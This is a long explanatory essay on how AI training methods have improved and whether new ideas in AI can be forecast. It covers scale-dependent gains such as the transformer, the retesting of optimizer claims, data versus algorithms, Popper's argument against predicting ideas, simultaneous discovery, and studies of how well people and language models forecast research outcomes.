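Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose gain clearly grew with scale, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 led developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger but the training text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that the two should grow at roughly the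 same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but by 3.7 at the largest budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The table shows the full breakdown at that 2023 budget. Because gains multiply, the shares are calculated from their logarithms, which add. For instance, the logarithm of 352 is 72% of the logarithm of 3,360.

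| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes together | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

These figures come from very small experiments. The largest transformer had about 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. The MIT group tested how the total changes if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured and the error at 10^16 FLOP is unchanged. It falls to 485× or rises to 35,860×, so it is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten either way. The group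 also notes that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning, which transformers have had for years. The ranking is more certain than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain under every assumption the group tried.

Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, may belong with the large changes. The MIT group counted it as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. These estimates disagree, but if either is right, mixture of experts alone contributed more than all the smaller refinements together.

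Scale dependence also explains why progress had looked like a steady stream of ideas. In 2024 researchers analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed for a given result halving about every eight months. But a company that adopted the transformer once and never changed its method again would also seem to improve if it trained with more compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against another transformer.

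Ideas that bring large gains can be hard to recognise because researchers try out new methods on small models, where a gain that grows with scale is still modest. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new method could even do worse than the old one in small tests but better in large ones, so researchers who ran only small tests would discard it. But Forethought notes that rising budgets make such ideas more obvious. For example, even a clumsily built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today.

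### Gains that disappear on retesting

Most published improvements turn out smaller when someone else measures them. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers proposing a method reported significantly larger gains from it than later papers that used it as one of several comparisons. Selection explains some of this difference, because a researcher who tries twenty variants and publishes the best has probably picked a lucky run as well as a good idea.

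The best-known check on the transformer itself is the 2021 paper *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, by Sharan Narang, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google. They rebuilt dozens of proposed modifications in a single codebase, trained each version on the same text and tested it on the same tasks, including translation, summarisation and question answering. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped mostly either were minor changes, such as a different activation function, or had been developed in the codebase the group used. This suggests that some of the gains reported for the other modifications had depended on details of the original programs. However, the group kept the training settings fixed, so a good modification that needed different settings would have looked like a failure.

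Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) addressed that objection in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by tuning each optimizer separately. An optimizer is the rule that turns the error signal for each weight into an adjustment. Most developers use AdamW, although many papers claim that some alternative reaches the same error 1.4 to 2 times faster. The group compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, using one to eight times the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. For models of up to about 500 million weights, they adjusted one setting at a time, keeping each change that helped, until nothing improved the result. They then extrapolated the best settings to the largest model.

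No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best were about 1.3 times as fast on most of the smaller models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights, where the advantage no longer led to better scores on practical tests. Many of the papers that introduced these optimizers had compared them with AdamW in a training recipe taken from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW about twice as fast on a small model. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed of training only because AdamW's learning rate had been badly chosen.

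One optimizer in the study, Sophia, had a claimed speed-up of 2×. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models under half a billion weights. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, so stopping a comparison halfway may lead to the wrong choice.

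These comparisons are easy to get wrong because error changes slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in error corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong setting can therefore produce a false speed-up of 1.4×, or hide a real one.

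Qiu and colleagues think something like this explains the shrinking gains. They worked out how the learning rate and a related setting should change as a model grows, then applied these rules to three of the newer optimizers, including one called Muon. All three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared. The two studies do not settle whether the gain at larger sizes is closer to 1.1× or 1.4×, but neither found the 2× that many papers had claimed.

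Gains of this size are still worth having. On a training run that costs $100 million, a 1.4× speed-up saves almost $29 million and a 1.1× speed-up about $9 million. Some developers have already adopted the new optimizer, Muon, for very large models. But it is a refinement, because it trains the same kind of network on the same task.

### More research for each advance

Other fields also need more and more research for each advance. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by measuring research productivity, which is a field's rate of progress divided by the number of researchers working on it. In their clearest case, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.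 They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. Across the US economy, it halved about every 13 years, so new lines of research had not made up for old ones running out.

A similar rough calculation works for AI. NeurIPS, the field's main conference, received about 1,500 papers in 2012 and more than 12,000 in 2023. The MIT group estimates that training efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year on average over that period. If that rate was steady, each paper in 2023 contributed about an eighth as much to the growth as one in 2012. The true fall may be steeper, since much of the later growth came from running a 2017 idea on larger computers. But counting papers is crude, because many have nothing to do with training efficiency and the leading companies no longer publish much of their best work.

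In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) guesses that, leaving aside the transformer and its proper settings, all improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to a gain of less than 10×, or about 30% a year. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who admits he has no experience training language models, and his figure relies heavily on the MIT study.

Byrnes expects diminishing returns because much of the work removes waste, and there is only so much waste to remove. If a training run uses 60% of its chips' rated speed, better programming can make it at most 1.67 times faster. Larger clusters and new chips create new waste, which keeps engineers busy without improving the method. A new method can raise the limit, and it also brings new inefficiencies to remove. After 2017, for example, tuning transformers offered many quick gains, while further work on LSTMs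 would probably have brought little.

### The dispute over lumpiness

Whether one team could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else depends partly on how uneven progress is. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could take a small team from an unimpressive system to one far beyond human ability. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same design, but humans can do vastly more. Hanson replied that in most technologies the gains come from many small improvements spread over many firms, and that he saw no good reason for AI to be different.

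The MIT figures suggest that Hanson was wrong about how the gains divide among ideas, at least in language models, but largely right about how they arrive. One idea accounts for 72% of the total, so the gains are very lumpy. But its advantage grew as developers spent more on compute, from about 77× at 2017 budgets to 352× at 2023 budgets. No single team kept the gain to itself, because Google had published the design and its rivals could use it.

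Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a similar spread. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he says developers regularly find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally "very large ones" worth about 10×. Matching one 10× improvement would take thirteen of 1.2×, even if none of them overlapped, and the ablations suggest that improvements usually overlap. Amodei put the overall rate of improvement at perhaps 4× a year. Byrnes doubts this, because it would mean a factor of thousands since 2018, and he suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they work together less efficiently and then fixes the problem, someone may count the fix as a better algorithm even though the extra chips are already in the compute figures.

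Byrnes uses his own count to defend a version of Yudkowsky's position. He thinks people working on a given method quickly get close to the best it can do, and that large gains after that require a new method. In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that the next such change will be far more abrupt than the transformer was. He expects a learning method closer to the human brain's, which could reach human-level ability with about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card. Computers that powerful already exist, so the gain would not have to wait for larger ones.

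One objection is that someone would have found such a profitable idea by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, but he gives a few examples of simple ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases. He also notes that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof may still turn out to be elegant. His main argument is that the human cortex exists, learns almost anything, and works in a way nobody understands.

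The brain shows that other powerful ways of learning are possible, but it is much weaker evidence that one simple idea could reproduce them. Byrnes argues that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome, but the human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes of information, enough for thousands of separate tricks. If the brain depends on many of them, researchers may have to find them one by one, as Hanson would expect.

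### New ideas or new data

The estimates so far mostly measure how well models predict text. Progress looks faster on tests of what models can do. The Epoch AI article's rough guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. At that rate, it would have fallen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024. The article describes this as hard to believe for two networks with such similar designs, and suggests that better training data explains much of the difference.

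Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* takes this view much further. The author matches four breakthroughs to four sources of data: deep networks to ImageNet, transformers to the text of the web, reinforcement learning from human feedback to people's judgements of answers, and reasoning models to programs that can check an answer. He argues that the underlying methods were decades old and that, without the transformer, some other design would have learned from the web. As evidence, he cites a project that spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it matched a BERT-style transformer trained on the same text.

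Patel and Han (2026) tested part of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text gave a 12.0× gain over the 2019 text, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7× gain. The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection held the pages that a trained filter had selected as most useful from a much larger web crawl.

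That is good evidence that data mattered more than refinements, but it can't show that data mattered more than the transformer, because every recipe in the study already used one. The advantage of better text may also shrink on large models. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity and gains a lot from careful selection, while a large one can absorb text of mixed quality. Forethought cites a study claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also argue that work on model design was valuable mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, a benefit their small experiments could not measure.

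Training a small model on the output of a larger one, called distillation, can save even more compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance for about 3% of its training compute, though someone had to train BERT first. This kind of data greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it would not have produced the ability originally.

Nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold drop could combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from more efficient programs and 8× from better data. The breakdown is only a plausible story, as he says, but no single factor in it comes close to explaining the whole drop.

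In its main comparison, the MIT group trained LSTMs and transformers on the same collection of web text, and the transformers improved faster with compute, so data is not the only thing that matters. The Freethink author may be right that some other design would have replaced the LSTM eventually, but that would have been a new idea too. The network that matched BERT is weak evidence against this, because its developers needed a year and already had a transformer to match.

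Large text collections and programs that can check answers both existed years before models could learn much from them, so new data was not always what researchers were waiting for. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, who largely agrees that progress comes from data, calls the success of reinforcement learning substantially a breakthrough in data, because it depended on better pretrained models. But he also credits new algorithms, and thinks changes in method were beginning to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024.

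## Whether a new idea can be predicted before anyone has it

Some philosophers hold that nobody can predict a new idea, even in principle. The best-known argument for this view is in Karl Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper, a philosopher of science, was attacking theories such as Marx's, which claim to find laws of history that forecast its next stages. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food.

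The argument depends on the claim about scientific knowledge. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for finding it convincing from the preface: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had a formal proof that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published it in 1982. A predictor that tried would get its answer only after the event.

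### The wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells a simpler example of Popper's in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

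1. To predict the content of a new idea, one has to state it.
2. Anyone who can state an idea already has it.
3. So nobody can predict the content of an idea that no one has had yet.

McDonough traces Popper's confidence to his belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, too disorderly for long-range prediction. But the wheel argument doesn't depend on this belief, because it doesn't involve chance. MacIntyre says that even a fully deterministic computer could not predict its own radically new concepts.

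The premise that a prediction has to state the idea is true only of detailed predictions. The man in the story could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy stones. That might have been a sensible forecast, and it describes what the invention would do without describing how it would work.

MacIntyre limits his claim to "radically new" concepts. He says a flying machine was not one, because anyone who knew about birds and machines could put the two together. By this standard, his claim excludes much of the recent history of AI, since the transformer and DeepSeek's R1 were largely new combinations of existing techniques. But his argument applies to new combinations too, because a person who picks out the useful one has already had the idea. The right combination can be as hard to name in advance as a new concept, since a hundred known techniques form 4,950 pairs and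 161,700 sets of three.

The other premise, that to state an idea is to have it, holds well for the wheel, because a good description of a wheel is nearly enough to make one. It holds less well for AI, where researchers can often describe a method long before they know whether it will work. STaR, for example, trained a model on its own successful reasoning in 2022, two years before o1. The argument also covers only one of the four dates in a method's life, its invention. Once someone has published a method, anyone can forecast when it will be demonstrated, adopted at the frontier or widely used.

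Popper's argument also doesn't rule out prediction by people who already have an idea and keep it to themselves. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's staff could predict that the public would soon see a model trained to reason, because they were building it. A breakthrough that surprises outsiders may have been easy for a few hundred employees to predict.

MacIntyre also argues from Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. He concludes that no program could pick out some of the unproved statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years. This doesn't follow, because a useful forecaster doesn't have to be right about every statement. Any proof that people find in ten years also has a limited length, so a program could in principle search through all the proofs up to that length. But the program would then have found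 the proof itself, just as someone who predicts the wheel by describing it has already invented it.

### Forecasting content and forecasting occurrence

A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win but not the grandmaster's moves, since predicting those would take a grandmaster's skill. Forecasts of new ideas divide in a similar way into forecasts of content, which predict what the idea will be, and forecasts of occurrence, which predict that an idea of some kind will appear and may include a date, a purpose or a probability.

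For example, in full attention the network compares every token with every earlier one, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of a million. Someone who knew this in 2018 could have forecast that researchers would publish substitutes that needed less computation within a few years, without being able to design one. By the end of 2020 researchers had published several. Some compared each token with only a chosen subset of the others (sparse attention), and some replaced the comparisons with a fixed-size running summary (linear attention). The forecast would have been right, but no one could have learned from it which substitute to build or whether any of them would replace full attention.

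The physicist David Deutsch thinks the limits are much stricter. He told Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that nobody forecasting energy production in 1900 could have included nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of energy. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage Zender quotes, he says no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. If he is right, a statement such as "there is a 30% chance of a breakthrough by 2030" has no rational basis.

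Deutsch accepts probabilities that come from a good explanation. In Russian roulette, for example, the chance of being shot is one in six because the gun has one bullet and six chambers. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but he told Walker that nobody can do so for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how often people will have ideas.

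*Refuting longtermism with Fermat's Last Theorem* supports him with the case of Andrew Wiles. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Wiles was close to giving up on his proof of the theorem and taking a last look at why his method had failed when he saw how to make it work. Nobody was better placed to judge the odds, yet his estimate was badly wrong. But this is a single case, and people tell the story because the proof succeeded. It shows that a researcher's sense of being close is unreliable, but the past record of many researchers may still be useful.

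The claim about probability goes too far. Almost anyone who knew the field would rightly take an even bet that some researcher will publish a new variant of attention next year, even though every new variant is a new idea. Deutsch's own views also seem to rely on forecasts that new ideas will occur. He says that attempts to foresee the unknowable are biased towards bad outcomes, and *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* asks how he can know the direction of the bias if the outcome is unknowable. He answers that people judge the future with today's knowledge, which is less than the future will have. But that assumes new solutions will keep arriving.

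His argument is stronger for rare and poorly understood events. A 30% chance of a breakthrough by 2030 can only come from judgement or a count of past cases, because there is no known mechanism to calculate it from, as there is in roulette. The estimate therefore deserves much less confidence than it appears to.

### Simultaneous discovery

People often have the same new idea independently at the same time, which would seldom happen if ideas came only from rare individual genius. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once a society has the necessary parts and a need for it.

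The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries that seem to have a single discoverer would have had more if others had not stopped work when they heard that someone had got there first.

In machine learning, several people discovered backpropagation separately. Two groups published the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data, within about four weeks of each other in December 2013 and January 2014.

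Lists like these contain only ideas that someone did have. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed how much this matters. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up at random for one. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with several and some with none. If the average is *m* hands per apple, the share of apples with exactly *k* hands is:

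*share = e^(−m) × m^k / k!*

The table compares the model's results for *m* = 1 with the 264 multiple discoveries that Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied.

| Independent discoverers | Expected among 1,000 ideas | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not counted |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The match is close for two, three and four discoverers. But in the model more than a third of the apples stay on the tree, although all of them were within reach. Frequent simultaneous discovery is therefore compatible with a large number of missed ideas, none of which could appear on Merton's list. (His larger number of cases with five or more discoverers suggests that some ideas are much easier to reach than others.)

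If researchers chose ideas at random, having three researchers per idea instead of one would reduce the share of ideas nobody tries to 5%. But researchers tend to crowd around the same few ideas. If a thousand groups are looking for a form of attention that needs less compute, it is reasonable to expect at least one to find it, and probably more. The same reasoning gives little support to forecasts about a neglected approach with only a handful of people working on it.

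What counts as the same idea also matters. Ogburn and Thomas included the steamboat and the telegraph, whose various inventors built rather different machines. The more loosely one describes an invention, the more inventors it has and the more inevitable it looks. A loose description can help a forecaster predict whether some kind of steamboat will appear, but not choose an engine for it.

### Recognising the idea once it exists

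Even a person who has read every published paper may not know which one contains the next breakthrough. One reason is that some methods help only at large scale, so a test that uses little compute may not show the gain.

Consider a hypothetical method that breaks even with the established one at 10^20 FLOP and whose compute-equivalent gain grows tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute:

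*f(C) = (C / 10^20)^(1/3)*

At 10^18 FLOP the gain is 0.22, so the new method needs about 4.6 times as much compute as the old one for the same result. At 10^23 FLOP it needs only a tenth as much as the old one. A chip doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish the small test in about 40 minutes and the large one in about eight years. A university group can easily afford the small test, which misleadingly favors the old method, but may be unable to afford the large one, which would reveal the new method's advantage.

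A careful researcher could avoid this problem by running several small tests. At 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, the new method would need 10, 4.6 and 2.2 times as much compute as the old one, and the trend would suggest that it was about to overtake the old method. But this works only if the researcher has tuned both methods properly at each size and the trend continues. This obstacle is practical, unlike Popper's, and more money or better testing can reduce it.

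### What can still be forecast

The ingredients of a new idea are often visible in advance. Reinforcement learning for reasoning needed a pretrained model that sometimes reached the right answer, and anyone could track how often models solved mathematics problems. Companies also order chips and build data centres well before they use them, so outsiders can estimate how much compute researchers will have in a year or two.

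Needs are visible too, because researchers publish the drawbacks and failures of the methods they use. People will probably look for ways to meet a need, but they may not find any, as Widrow's group learned when it tried to train hidden units. Forecasting a need can also change the result. McDonough argues that Marx, by publishing his account of capitalism's faults, taught capitalists how to prevent the revolution he predicted. In AI, a forecast may instead help bring about what it predicts, since a widely read claim that the field needs a form of attention that uses less compute will probably draw more people to the problem.

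Forecasters can also forecast how often breakthroughs will occur by counting past ones and assuming a similar pace, although the count is small and the pace may change. MacIntyre accepts that one can explain how many discoveries a period produces, even though nobody could have predicted the particular ones.

People can work out some consequences of an idea before anyone has it. Popper wrote that his argument did not rule out predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as the predictions of economic theory. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, defends this against Brett Hall, who thinks nobody can have "expected results" where people are involved. If a substitute for attention needs computation only in proportion to a text's length, then however it works, a text ten times as long will need ten times as much computation, instead of the roughly hundred times as much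 that attention needs.

Consequences that depend on people's later choices are much less certain. Deutsch imagines someone in 1900 who learns that nuclear power is coming. That person might sensibly predict that the world will burn far less coal and oil by the middle of the century, and that carbon dioxide will not build up in the air. The prediction would be wrong because an environmental movement, which nobody in 1900 knew was coming, would turn people against nuclear power.

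## How well researchers and forecasters have predicted new methods

Most AI forecasts predict what systems will be able to do and when. Forecasts of the methods behind those abilities are much rarer and harder to score. The track records of the two kinds of forecast should be assessed separately, because someone can extend a trend in test scores fairly accurately without knowing what will keep the scores rising.

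Even people who study a new method closely can miss its importance. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, wrote "The Annotated Transformer", a guide that explains the design alongside working code. In a podcast episode with Potts (2022), he said that the transformer was obviously useful for translation right away, but that he did not think he could have foreseen how much it would matter in the rest of machine learning.

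### The Frankle and Rush wager

By October 2022 Rush had made a public bet with Jonathan Frankle, another machine learning researcher. The proposition, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet for it and Rush bet against it.

Traders on Manifold, where people bet play money on predictions and the price serves as a probability, gave Frankle's side a 56% chance in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland posed a similar question on Metaculus, which combines its users' estimates: *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. The combined estimate rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% during 2025 and 98% by October of that year.

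The wager covers anything "Transformer-like", so it should be easier to satisfy than the Metaculus question, which covers "transformer models". Yet the wager's price on Manifold was 34 points lower than the Metaculus forecast. One likely reason is that neither group had much at stake. Only 19 people had forecast on Metaculus, and a Manifold trader who is sure of the answer has to tie up play money until 2027 to profit. Traders may also be unsure how the judges will read "Transformer-like".

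That wording matters because of hybrid models, which mix full-attention layers with layers that need less computation and keep a running summary of the text, much as an LSTM does. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists hybrids from several developers, including China's Qwen and Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron, and reports that they all work best with a mix of the two kinds of layer. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, also found that such mixtures can balance quality and computation well, especially on long texts.

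Suppose the best model on 1 January 2027 has 48 layers, of which 12 use full attention and 36 keep a running summary. Frankle could claim a win because of the attention layers, and Rush could reply that three-quarters of the model's layers belong to the family that the transformer replaced. According to one Manifold trader who asked him, Rush accepts a mixture of experts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader thought a transformer with added parts should count if those parts would not be breakthroughs on their own, but people could still disagree about whether a hybrid meets that test.

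Other markets define a new architecture differently. In Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components counts as a new architecture if the model is also much better in some important way. The market's price was 46%, but only three people had traded. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, the judge promised to resolve close calls in favour of transformers. The same 48-layer model could therefore resolve one market in favour of transformers and count as a new architecture in another.

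Frankle looks likely to win, since even the hybrid models still rely on attention. But his bet was about network design, and the biggest change in method since 2022 was in training, so someone could have predicted the bet's outcome correctly without foreseeing reinforcement learning for reasoning. One trader sold a position against transformers after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

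### Guessing which idea will test better

Researchers make smaller forecasts whenever they choose which experiment to run. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured how good these forecasts are. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and removed the results. The forecaster had to predict which idea had performed better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after June 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the language model they used.

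The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a program that searched for and summarised earlier papers. This system chose correctly 77% of the time. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and marked inconsistent answers as wrong. A forecaster who guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one who guessed once per pair and kept the same answer would score 50%.

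The group also recruited 25 researchers and gave them 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but this favours the humans because those experts were picked after the results were known. The system's lead over the majority was only seven pairs, however, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgement. Researchers choosing a project would normally think for longer and try something small first.

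Another problem is that an idea counts as the winner if it won in a published paper. The optimizer studies showed how often an inventor's reported gain disappears when someone else tunes the older method properly. A system trained on such papers may learn which method tends to look better in print. Wen and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a small test of unpublished ideas that other researchers had spent about 100 hours each implementing. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. This is a more believable estimate of its skill, but the sample is very small.

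The 2026 follow-ups suggest that this skill is real but limited. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), two general-purpose models with no special training picked the better of two machine learning programs in 61.5% and 58.8% of 18,438 comparisons. A rule that always favoured the more complex program scored 50.8%. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model that scored 77.1% on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. However, the training and test ideas came from the same years. On 705 pairs from 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis, neither GPT-5 nor any of the trained models reached 50%. Those scores are still well above guessing at random each time, because the study used the same strict scoring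 rule.

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't require predicting how large the gain will be, but telling a breakthrough from a refinement does. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can predict the size of a gain. They had AI models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight tasks, such as predicting taxi fares, and ran each one. Five leading models then predicted the new score after seeing the idea and the code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its predictions had an *R²* of 0.49, meaning they accounted for about half of the variation in the actual results.

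All five models underestimated the large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of results), Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. This looks like timidity, but a forecaster with incomplete information should predict something closer to the average. If predictions are as accurate as possible given what the forecaster knows, then on average:

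*predicted change = R² × actual change*

With an *R²* of 0.49 and an actual change of 2, the prediction should be about 1.0, so Opus 5.5 predicted slightly too large a change, if anything. For the same reason, an expert who can only partly tell good ideas from bad ones will usually underestimate the few that turn out to be very good, even without a bias against new ideas.

These experiments tested changes to small programs, and none tested anything like the transformer. But people or models whose predictions explain half the variation in the results of routine changes are unlikely to predict the results of unfamiliar ones any better.

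### Predicting what researchers will try

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues came closest to testing forecasts of new methods themselves. They gave AI agents the literature published in four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared the proposals with the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026. Another model checked whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rarer matches counted for more.

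By this measure, human researchers' 2026 papers in each area overlapped with one another by only 11% to 14%, and the agents' proposals reached 18% of that level on average. The agents often picked problems that researchers went on to study but rarely proposed the approaches those researchers used. Larger groups of agents and more information about the field helped little. The two of the six models that finished training before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than the newer models did, so any 2026 papers in the newer models' training data gave them no obvious advantage.

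This fits the argument that forecasting the content of an idea is much harder than forecasting that people will work on a problem. But the agents were asked to write good proposals, not to guess what others would publish, so a proposal that matched no paper might have been an opportunity that everyone missed. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which was which, and the proposals that matched no paper received the lowest ratings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the largest gap was in ratings of how likely an idea was to succeed, which the experts in the 2025 study predicted no better than chance.

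AI agents that can run experiments have also shown little sign of inventing new methods. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on the same eight research problems, with up to 40 hours on one graphics chip for each attempt. A separate AI program wrote the code, so the test measured how well participants chose and interpreted experiments. Opus 5.5 matched the result of the best human attempt in less than half the computing time.

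Jaffe and Sherburn then had an AI model sort 540 of the final submissions by novelty. A submission counted as "Invented" only if some structural part of it did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 met this standard, and neither did any of the experts' submissions, 72% of which were new combinations of published parts. The lack of inventions is not very surprising given 40 hours of computing. The standard is also so strict that the transformer might not have met it, because attention and most of its other parts had already been published.

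### Past forecasts of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) collected 95 published predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found that the experts contradicted one another considerably, and concluded that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

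People still repeat Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of expert and non-expert predictions, but it was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to errors in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public dataset does not divide people into experts and non-experts, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out. The separate finding that experts disagree with one another is enough to show that many of their predictions must be wrong, since AI can't arrive on several different dates.

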